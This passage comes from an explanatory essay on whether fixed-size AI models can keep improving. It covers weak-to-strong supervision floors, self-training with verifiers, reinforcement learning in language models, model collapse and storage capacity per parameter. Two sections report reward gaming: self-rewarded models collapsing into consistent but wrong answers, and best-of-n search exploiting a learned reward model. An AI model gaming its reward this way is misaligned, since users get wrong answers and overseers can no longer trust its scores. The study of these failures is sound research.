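PGR can therefore approach 1 even though the student's loss has a floor. As the supervisor improves, the floor falls faster than the supervisor's loss, so the gap shrinks and the student can close a larger share of it. A poor supervisor leaves much less room for improvement. If its loss is 0.9, no chain that meets the proof's conditions can close even half the gap.

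The proofs assume that training has a property called shrinkage optimality, which means that multiplying all the trained model's predictions by the same number between 0 and 1 can't make them fit the training labels better. A straight line fitted by least squares has this property, because if smaller predictions had fitted better, least squares would have produced them. Gradient training that starts from zero also has it, no matter when it stops, and so does training with a convex penalty on distance from zero.

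The proofs don't depend on the student's size or on its features being random. The features can even come from pretraining, provided the layer on top starts from zero. So within this class, a larger student can't get below the floor.

### Why only the first supervisor matters

The floor for a chain follows from a limit on the size of the models' predictions, measured by their average square. The right answers have size 1. The first supervisor is shrinkage-optimal with respect to the right answers, so its predictions have size at most 1 − L. A student that is shrinkage-optimal with respect to its supervisor can't make larger predictions than that supervisor, so no model in a chain of such students can make predictions larger than 1 − L.

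We can treat each model as an arrow whose length is the square root of its size. The right answer is an arrow of length 1, and every model in the chain has a length of at most √(1 − L). The tip of a model's arrow is therefore at least 1 − √(1 − L) from the tip of the right answer's, and squaring that distance gives the minimum loss. With L = 0.5, the models' arrows are at most 0.707 long, so the distance is at least 0.293 and the loss is at least 0.086.

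A single student can't reach as low a loss as a chain of students because turning the arrow shortens it. The first supervisor's arrow points partly in the wrong direction, and a student that turns through an angle θ towards the right answer has an arrow at most cos θ times as long as its supervisor's. One large turn shortens the arrow a lot, but many small turns adding up to the same angle shorten it very little. With L = 0.5, the lowest possible loss falls from 0.191 with one student to about 0.145 with two and 0.098 with ten. A longer chain can approach 0.086 but never go below it.

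These are best cases. Reaching them would mean choosing each student's features so that it turned by exactly the right amount towards the right answer, which requires knowing the right answer. A chain without that help may stop improving much earlier or get worse. If every student in the earlier example stops at t = 5, the second one has copied only 0.24% of the original noise and still has 98.7% of the useful signal. But each student loses a little of the signal and nothing in the chain restores it, so after 100 students only about half is left.

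### Noise and missing knowledge

The floors allow a good supervisor to produce a much better student, but they don't guarantee it. Oliveira and Paquette give an example in which the supervisor's loss is small and the student can barely improve on that loss. The right answer in their example is almost entirely a degree-two pattern, with a share of about 1/d at degree four. The supervisor has around d³ units, which is enough to learn the degree-two part but not the degree-four part.

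In 100 dimensions, the degree-four pattern that the supervisor misses might make up 1% of the right answer. The supervisor's loss, L, is then also on the order of 1%, and a floor of L² would allow a student loss on the order of 0.01%. But the pattern is almost completely absent from the supervisor's labels, so a student can't learn it from them, however large the student is and whenever its training stops. Even the best student therefore improves on its supervisor by at most a constant factor.

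Even when the supervisor can learn every part of the answer, there may be no ideal time to stop training the student. In a second example, the supervisor has about d⁵ units and can learn both patterns, but the degree-four pattern is extremely faint. By the time the student has learned that pattern, it has also started to copy degree-four noise. The best possible loss is then about L^(5/3) instead of L². If L were 0.001, the loss would be 0.00001 instead of 0.000001, ignoring constant factors. This is still a large improvement on L, and for any fixed target that the supervisor can fully learn, a suitable stopping time gives an improvement that grows with d.

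This distinction between noise and missing knowledge matters more for the claim of unlimited improvement than the exact floors. A chain can correct noise in the first supervisor's labels, but if those labels contain no information about some part of the task, the student must learn that part from another source.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a related conclusion in a different theoretical framework. It shows that training a student on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer, because the labels are biased. Mixing in data from the student's original source generally doesn't help either, because that data is biased too.

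### Repairing a badly trained supervisor

The results so far assume the best possible supervisor for its size. Real supervisors learn from limited and partly incorrect data, and may fit the mistakes in it. This leaves the student more errors to correct, and its own error can fall below the floors as a result.

The table applies only to supervisors that are shrinkage-optimal with respect to the right answers. Suppose a supervisor has learned the right signal at full strength but has also memorised noise, giving it a loss of 0.5. It does not meet this condition, because scaling down its predictions would lower its loss. A student that removed the noise and kept the signal would have a loss of zero, which is below the minimum of 0.191 that the table gives for a supervisor with that loss.

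Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, proved how large such repairs can be. Both the supervisor and the student learn from finite data using ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The paper compares how quickly their losses fall as the supervisor gets more correct labels. In some cases, the supervisor is so badly tuned that its loss doesn't fall at all, yet the student's loss falls at the best rate any method could achieve on the supervisor's original data.

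But they also found that no student can improve on the rate of a well-tuned supervisor. The best rate is the same for both:

loss ∝ n^(−c), with c = 2αr / (1 + 2αr)

for r up to 1. Here n is the number of labels from which the supervisor learned, α describes how quickly the features' importance falls off, and r describes how easy the right answer is to express with them. If α = 2 and r = 0.5, then c is 2/3, so a hundredfold reduction in loss takes a thousand times as many labels. Passing the knowledge on to a student doesn't change that exponent. The student can recover accuracy that the supervisor wasted through poor tuning, but the information still comes from the original labels.

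For the rate to improve, the student must be effectively simpler than its supervisor, meaning that it fits fewer of the fine details in its data. A student with more units can still meet this condition if its penalty is strong enough. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, likewise trace some gains to a student making up for a supervisor whose penalty was too weak. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), an analysis of linear regression, the student is deliberately made "weaker" by training for fewer steps, which filters out noise and lets it beat its supervisor.

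A student can outperform its supervisor without a size advantage or a penalty. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave supervisor and student the same features and training method, and trained both until they fitted their data exactly. The student could still outperform the supervisor if it saw the right number of newly labelled examples. It doesn't learn enough of the signal if it sees too few, and it can learn the supervisor's noise as well if it sees too many. Depending on the data, the numbers that work can form a single interval or two separate ones, and in some cases any number of examples below the number of input dimensions works.

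This proof shows that a model can improve without growing, which counts against the claim that weak-to-strong gains always require a larger student. But the improvement comes from removing noise that the supervisor picked up from its own limited data. The proof doesn't show that the same model can keep improving round after round.

### What pretraining changes

The proofs of the floors don't cover the students in most of the OpenAI experiments, because Burns and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models, which don't start from zero. Medvedev and colleagues say their limits don't cover a student that fine-tunes a pretrained top layer from its existing weights. They compare this case to a student who speaks Chinese and outperforms a teacher who doesn't.

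In the early-stopping formula, slow directions are still near their starting values when training stops. Those values can be zero, but in a pretrained student they are whatever pretraining set them to. If pretraining set them correctly, the student can be excellent at things the supervisor's labels never contained. In the extreme case, it was already better than its supervisor before it trained on those labels.

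Pretrained features alone don't have the same effect. If researchers freeze a pretrained network and train a new output layer on it from zero, the floors still apply. The features may make learning easier, but the labels have to supply all the information about how to combine them.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a student that uses weak labels to complete what it partly learned in pretraining. The student is a reward model, and the reward for each task depends on one direction in a d-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a smaller, s-dimensional subspace that contains this direction, but has not identified the direction itself. The weak supervisor is a small network that has already learned it.

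The student can then find the direction using about s^(3/2) examples. The supervisor, which started with the same information about the subspace, needed about d^(p/2) × s^((p−2)/2), where p measures how hard the signal is to detect. With d = 10,000, s = 100 and p = 4, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the student needs a thousand examples and the supervisor ten billion. Much of this difference arises because the student can generate examples within the relevant subspace and has a supervisor that has already learned the direction.

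This mathematical model of elicitation makes precise how a little weak supervision could draw out substantial abilities. In this result, the student's error can't go below its supervisor's, so the student isn't guaranteed to find the direction more accurately. The student's advantage is that it learns the new task with little supervision and keeps its other abilities, whereas ordinary fine-tuning in the same model can damage abilities that resemble the new one.

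Pretraining therefore lets a student escape the floors, but this doesn't show that later students in a chain can keep doing so. If they are all copies of one model, each brings the same knowledge.

### Accuracy, calibration and outside information

The floors apply to squared error, which can be high even when every answer is correct. Suppose the right answers are +1 and −1, and a supervisor with a loss of 0.9 outputs one-tenth of the right answer plus random noise of typical size 0.3. It gets the sign right about 63% of the time. A student that removes the noise outputs +0.1 or −0.1, so it gets the sign right every time, even though its loss is 0.81, well above the floor of 0.646.

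Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, proved that something like this can happen in classification. In their setting, the supervisor's labels approach random guessing as the problem grows. Under some conditions the student still learns to classify correctly, and under others it guesses too. So the claim that a student can't "boost" a barely competent supervisor holds for squared error under the conditions above, but not for accuracy in general. The highest PGRs in the table don't limit the accuracy-based PGRs that Burns and colleagues reported.

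In the same example, one outside fact is enough to get below the floor. If training also used the fact that the right answers have size 1, the student could multiply its outputs by ten and have a loss of zero. This breaks the shrinkage condition, because the student's predictions become larger than its supervisor's. It works only because the student's answers were already all in the right proportion. If the supervisor had missed part of the task entirely, multiplying the outputs would not recover that part.

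More inputs labelled by the same supervisor can't help a student overcome the floors, because the proofs already allow an unlimited supply of them. New correct labels can, because they give the student information that didn't come from that supervisor. The filters in the chess chain used such labels. The proofs also don't cover training with a verifier, because the student then learns from the results of the checks as well as from its supervisor.

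## Improving a model of fixed size with checkers, search and practice

A verifier can reject answers that a weak supervisor would have accepted, so it provides information that the supervisor's labels lack. It can do this without being given the solution. For example, a short program can confirm that a list is in alphabetical order without containing a method for sorting it.

### Generate, check, train, repeat

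In the usual loop, the model makes many attempts at each problem and a verifier checks them. The developer then trains the model on the attempts that passed, and the improved model tries again.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of this approach, *STaR*, on GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. The model wrote out its reasoning on multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that led to right answers. When it failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. Accuracy reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained directly on the answers and 73.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times as large. Both versions of GPT-J used the same answers, so the extra 12.5 points came from training on reasoning the model had written itself.

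The loop can only learn from problems that the model sometimes solves. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 16 attempts will give it at least one correct solution to learn from about 81% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, this happens for about one in 600 problems. Progress therefore depends on a supply of problems that the model sometimes solves but not reliably.

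The check can also be a test of whether training helped. In SEAL, a system from MIT, a model reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them. According to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*, the system keeps the notes that improve the model's later answers and trains it to write more like them. A 7B model correctly answered about 33% of questions on the passages before studying them, and training on the passages alone barely helped. After the model learned to write better notes, training on them raised its score to 47%. The notes took their facts from the passages but put them in a form the model could learn from more easily.

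A verifier can improve a model's answers without retraining the model. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model with 6 billion parameters write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and used a second trained model, the verifier, to pick the best. This slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that answered each problem once. This kind of search uses more computation per question instead of a larger model.

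Repeating the loop has not produced unlimited gains in language models. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) found that several rounds helped on competition mathematics, but in programming most of the gain came in the first round and further rounds made results worse. The model had overfitted to a fixed and fairly small set of programming problems. Continued improvement therefore requires new problems as well as a verifier.

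### Go from random play

The rules of a board game serve as a verifier, as they did for AlphaZero, and every game creates new positions to learn from. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, described AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules alone. AlphaGo Zero is the clearest case of a very large gain in a network of fixed size.

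The network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in training, the program explored about 1,600 continuations, using the network to decide which were worth exploring. This search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The researchers then trained the network to predict the moves that search had favored and the game's winner. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. A new version of the network took over generating training games only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the current one.

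The network began by playing random moves. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Its random initial parameters contained no skill at Go to elicit, so practice added the skill, while the number of parameters stayed the same.

Search remained important at the end of training. A second network, twice as deep and trained for 40 days, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. By the Elo formula, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games, even though the two have identical parameters. So at any point in training, the network could still have learned a great deal from its own search.

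### Whether each network size levels off

Jones (*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, 2021) trained players of this kind at Hex, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Strength rose steadily with training compute, by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase, until play was perfect. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Each tenfold increase in training compute could also replace a roughly fifteenfold increase in search during play. But each point on the curve of strength against compute comes from whichever network did best with that amount of compute, so the curve combines the effects of network size and practice.

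Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, separated them. They trained networks of many sizes at Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players also rotate parts of the board. When training compute was not the bottleneck, playing strength followed

strength ∝ N^0.88

where N is the number of parameters. Strength here means that a player twice as strong as its opponent wins two games for each one it loses. Doubling the parameters multiplies strength by about 1.84, so the larger network wins about 65% of games. A tenfold increase is worth about 350 Elo points.

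In these games, networks of each size levelled off, and larger ones generally reached a higher level of play. This is the best experimental support for the view that a model of fixed size eventually stops improving, even with a perfect verifier and unlimited practice.

But the height of the plateau doesn't depend on size alone. Neumann and Gros later reported, in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), that larger networks played worse in some games. The training data contained unusually many positions from the end of the game, and the larger networks seemed to learn those at the expense of more important early positions. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) beat AlphaZero's playing strength with an eighth of the computation by changing how the network represents the board. A plateau shows where one design stops improving under one training method,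 and a better method may raise it. For games this complex, nobody yet knows how strong a network with a given number of parameters could become under the best possible method.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability to language models?

Developers of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 use reinforcement learning in a similar loop, on problems with checkable answers. But a language model doesn't start this training from random parameters, so the gains could come from eliciting abilities it already has.

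Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. They used mathematics, programming and questions about images to compare base models with the same models after reinforcement learning.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when each had dozens or hundreds of attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts at each, a 7B base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On Minerva, a set of harder quantitative questions, a 32B base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version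 at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models.

A made-up example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose training makes a model more reliable but less varied, so that its chance of solving the first problem rises from 20% to 90% and its chance of solving the second falls from 2% to 0%. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

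One reply is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses at each problem would get about 64% of them right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, with another language model judging the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32B model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts.

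Luck can't fully explain the original result. The base models also caught up in programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing the tests. Yue's group also read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. But the stricter measure shows that the AIME figures overstate what base models can do.

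Another reply concerns the amount of training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. On tasks that the original already did well, many-attempt scores hardly changed or fell, as in the earlier experiments. Mathematics is one of the subjects that pretraining covers best, so experiments that rely heavily on it will tend to show little gain from reinforcement learning.

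Ordinary training has trouble extending a model's abilities because the loop needs some successes, and every attempt tends to fail on problems just outside the model's reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore argues that the order of training matters, and that a curriculum can take a model past the boundary that standard training leaves in place. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead used partial credit, on families of programming puzzles that a model never solved. They first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, then only for complete solutions. After a long period of almost no success, accuracy rose sharply to near 100% on some of the puzzles.

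These results are compatible, because longer training can add new solutions once the model has some success on the hard problems. The distinction also matters less when the loop repeats. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It completes the task about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate to 95% for each step, and this carries over to the longer task, the model completes it 21% of the time. The model could already do each step, but completing the task is in practice a new ability, and the model can now learn from its successes at it.

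### Unused ability in a small model

An MIT experiment shows how much ability a model can have that its scores don't reflect. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published in November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra could run Python and make a limited number of trial runs, but could not use ordinary training. It changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total, and raised the small model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

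The small model kept repeating parts of its reasoning until it ran out of space. The edit cut the share of its answers that hit the length limit from 93% to 33%. The researchers write that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". They also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself and so had no single obstruction to remove. Its MATH-500 score went from 6.8% to 7.7% at best, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site.

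A comparison in *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) makes this explanation more convincing. The unedited Qwen model already scored 41.0% with its long reasoning mode switched off, so most of the improvement restored performance that a user could have had by changing that setting.

Syed also repaired the fault with ordinary training. He had the model answer 7,498 practice problems four times each, kept the answers that were finished and correct, and trained a small number of weights on them, which is one round of the generate-and-check loop. Changing 140 weights raised the score from 15.4% to 39.0% when answers had to fit within 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). In a run that changed 1,398 weights, 50 examples were enough. With reasoning mode off, the edited models scored about the same as before. When about 140,000 weights were changed, even choosing them at random worked, so an edit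 as large as Astra's is not especially small for this fault.

With the longer limit of 32,768 tokens, the model scored 52.1% with Astra's edit alone and 62.2% with Astra's edit and a weakened version of Syed's. So the model had more unused ability than either edit alone had revealed, and it may have still more.

A large benchmark gain from reinforcement learning is also weak evidence of new ability unless the experimenters check what the model could do before training. Shao and colleagues, whose 2025 result Syed cites, rewarded a 7B mathematics model at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, because training had amplified useful habits from pretraining.

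Editing weights can add ability in principle. Hindustan Times reports that Astra also wrote the weights of a network that could play Go, and *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) describes a system called WeightCode that installs new capabilities in a model. In such cases, the knowledge comes from a much more capable editor, so this is a form of strong-to-weak teaching. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) found that completed edits roughly matched fine-tuning and concluded that the method adds "legibility, not accuracy". *WeightBench* (2026) found that models still lack the precision to repair large language models without damaging them elsewhere.

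### What happens when nothing checks the output

If a model trains on its own output without a check, small errors accumulate. Suppose someone fits a bell curve to 100 measurements, draws 100 new values from it, fits a new curve to those values, and keeps repeating the process. With the standard estimate, the variance shrinks by 1% per round on average, because a finite sample tends to miss rare values. After 100 rounds, the variance is down to about 37% of the original and the mean has drifted as well, even though no step contained a mistake in the usual sense.

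Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) saw the same effect in language models. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, they fine-tuned a small model on encyclopedia articles, used it to generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models increasingly produced likely phrases and lost the rare ones. They also began to produce text that the original model would almost never have written. Keeping 10% of the original data in each round greatly reduced the damage.

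The model collapse result depends on discarding earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data each round with adding to it. In their analysis of linear regression, if each dataset replaces the last, the error from noise grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds it is 100 times as large as after the first. If the datasets accumulate, it never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value. Keeping old data can therefore prevent collapse, but it doesn't by itself improve the model.

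A model can improve for a while by checking itself. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues had a model answer each question many times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. This more than doubled a 7B model's score on AIME 2024 without any correct labels. The method works when the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. But the reward is the same whether the consensus is right or wrong, and the easiest way for a model to earn it is to give the same answer to every question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that long training on such a reward ended in a sudden collapse, after the model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct. Zhou and colleagues' finding that relabelling made a student overconfident looks like an early stage of the same failure.

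### A checker can be much weaker than what it checks

In mathematics, the outside checker doesn't have to be as capable as the model, which makes the need for one a less severe limit. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it in about six weeks with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument.

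Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, is a small piece of code that applies the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts it with a modern AI model: the kernel is literal and uses no statistical judgement. It could not have found the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, or any other proof of interest. Yet Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct the next day. Two independent checkers took about 28 minutes and 3 minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

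Such a weak checker is reliable because every step in the proof is small enough to check mechanically, and the checker rejects the whole proof if any step is wrong. People still had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the real Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumed nothing extra. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland found that the main theorems depend only on three standard axioms. But people didn't have to understand the argument. Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understood it yet.

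A fixed program of modest size, such as Lean, can check proofs from a model of any ability, so in formal mathematics the quality of the labels need never fall as students improve. This counts strongly against the idea that a supervisor must become more capable as its student does. It doesn't show how far a model of fixed size could improve with such a checker, because the model also needs enough capacity to learn from the labels.

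Learned verifiers can also be smaller than the model they check. With a fixed amount of computation, Cobbe's group got better results from a large model with a small verifier than from the reverse. But a learned verifier makes mistakes, and search tends to find wrong answers that it rates highly.

### Tasks without a reliable checker

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6B reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then selected chatbot answers that the smaller models rated highly. If a program picks the best of n answers, the true quality of its pick follows

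gain = d(α − βd), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

where d measures how far selection has moved the output from the original model's, and α and β are constants for each reward model. At first, more selection helps. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond that point selection increasingly finds answers that the verifier overrates. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best number of candidates is about 1,400, and picking from more makes the result worse. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline. A learned verifier can therefore support some rounds of improvement, but the loop can't run indefinitely unless the verifier also improves.

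Many important tasks have no reliable checker. No program can settle whether an essay is good, whether legal advice was wise, whether a research question deserves a year of work or whether a model is honest about its reasons. Predicting which chatbot answers people will prefer also lacks such a checker, which helps explain why it was the hardest task in the original OpenAI experiment. Other tasks have checkers that are slow or incomplete. A laboratory experiment can test a drug, but it may take months, and nobody can check a ten-year forecast until ten years have passed. A program can pass all its software tests and still be wrong in a case that nobody thought to include.

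Practice also can't supply facts that don't follow from anything the model has. Everything AlphaGo Zero learned by computation was in principle a consequence of the rules of Go, but a person's birth date doesn't follow from any set of rules. A model could guess dates until a verifier accepted one, but the verifier would need a record of the answer, and the model would need somewhere to store it.

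## How much knowledge a model's parameters can hold

Researchers measure a model's stored factual knowledge in bits. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss, and recording a day of the week takes about 2.8 bits. The argument that progress needs larger models depends on how many bits a parameter can hold and how much of a model's ability consists of stored facts.

### Invented people and random strings

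Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They chose these details at random, wrote them up as short English biographies, and trained models from scratch only on these biographies.

The details are random, so the amount of information they contain is easy to calculate. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, for example, so a birth date takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. All the details together come to about 47 bits per person, plus a few for the name. The place of work adds almost nothing, because it follows from the employer.

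The researchers used each model's accuracy to calculate the smallest number of bits it could have stored. This came to about 2 bits per parameter, whatever the model's depth, width or overall size. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the information about roughly four million of these people.

Models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training, though not always in the same words. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. When useless text made up seven-eighths of the training data, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Starting every useful passage with a marker similar to a web address reduced the drop to a factor of two.

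Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data with no meaning at all. Each training example was a string of 64 tokens, picked at random from a list of 2,048. There is no pattern to learn in such strings, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each token contains 11 bits of information, which makes 704 bits per string. The researchers then calculated

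stored bits = bits in the data − bits still needed to reconstruct the data with the model's help

Models memorised small datasets completely, but with larger ones the amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so models used very little of the extra precision for storage.

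The two estimates differ partly because they are based on different data and accounting. The biographies also required models to learn some English and to connect each detail with the right name, which may have used some capacity. Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

At these rates, a trillion parameters would hold 2 to 3.6 trillion bits, or 250 to 450 gigabytes. The parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the memorised information would be between an eighth and a quarter of the file's size. This is a long extrapolation, since the models trained on random strings had at most 20 million parameters.

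Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that seven billion parameters, each storing 2 bits of knowledge, are enough to hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. If that is right, this knowledge alone doesn't require a very large model. The need for larger models comes from the enormous number of facts that few people write about.

### Learning after the room runs out

Once a model trained on random strings is full, training it on more strings can't increase the total it has memorised. Real text is different because it has patterns. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary web text at first memorised individual passages. Once the information in the dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about each passage and became better at predicting text it had never seen.

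As the dataset grew towards the model's capacity, performance on new text got worse, and it improved only after the dataset exceeded that capacity. One explanation is that a model without room to store every passage separately has to store what passages have in common, which also tends to apply to new text.

Popular models are far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained on about seven terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of that text. So a model can be full in this sense and still improve a great deal, which weakens the argument that, because capacity is finite, further gains need more parameters.

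Arbitrary facts don't benefit in the same way. Knowing one museum's founding year barely helps predict another's, so the two facts can share little storage, and a full model can store a new one only by losing other information.

### Obscure questions for real models

Bojie Li (2026) studied this outside the laboratory in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, testing models that companies and research groups had already released. (Allen-Zhu's co-author is a different Li.) The study first appeared in April 2026, and the figures here are from a later revision. Its 1,400 questions cover facts such as the year a museum opened, or a computer scientist's research area together with one paper, system or colleague. Li left out questions whose answers follow from a rule.

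Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six "landmark" models. Five had known sizes of 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and about 1,000 billion parameters, and the sixth was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the 32B model answers it correctly and the 7.6B model doesn't. Tier 7 contains questions that none of the six answered correctly. A model's overall score is its average score across the tiers, with no credit for a wrong answer or a refusal.

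Li then compared scores with size for 93 open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. They ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and came from 19 developers. The best fit was

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + a constant

with an R² of 0.91, which means that size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

Under a logarithmic law, each equal gain in score requires multiplying the model's size by the same factor. Here, every tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 points, and every doubling adds about 5. On the fitted line, a model with 10 billion parameters scores about 40%, one with 100 billion scores 56%, and one with a trillion scores 72%. Gaining one more point takes 16% more parameters, which is 1.6 billion for the 10-billion-parameter model and 160 billion for the trillion-parameter model.

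This is compatible with storage that grows in direct proportion to size. A model ten times as large can store ten times as many facts, but most of the additional facts are obscure, and each tier has only 200 questions regardless of how many such facts exist. Li's method of sorting the questions also builds in some of the logarithmic shape. Each of the five landmarks of known size is, on average, about seven times as large as the one before it. A model that moves up one landmark should gain about one tier out of seven, or 14 points, which alone would produce a gain of about 17 points for every tenfold increase in size. The discovery is how closely models from so many developers follow the same line.

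The R² may overstate the fit, because Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark model got right and a larger one got wrong. But an experiment with different material also found that recall rises with size. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Among the 16 models that use all their parameters for every word, model size and the amount of literature on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. Within single model families, they explained 74% to 94%.

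In the Llama family, a tenfold increase in model size raised the score for references by about 22 points on a 100-point scale. Across all the families, a tenfold increase in the literature on a topic raised it by about 8 points. More text about a subject can therefore make up for a smaller model, but only in large amounts.

Li found that the training text also has to contain the specific fact. For places and institutions with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47%. People often mention a famous bridge without saying when it opened. This fits the experiments with invented biographies, in which storage depended on how often each fact appeared. A model may therefore fail to recall some facts because they weren't repeated enough in its training text, even if it had room to store them.

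### All the parameters or only the active ones

Mixture-of-experts models help separate the effects of storage from those of computation, because they hold many more parameters than they use for any one word. Among the 41 models of this type in Li's sample, total parameter count predicted scores better than active parameter count did (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41).

The gap in R² makes the difference look larger than it is. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), an independent reanalysis of the April version, reports that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters. Such a narrow range tends to lower R². Estimates of a model's size from its score are typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones.

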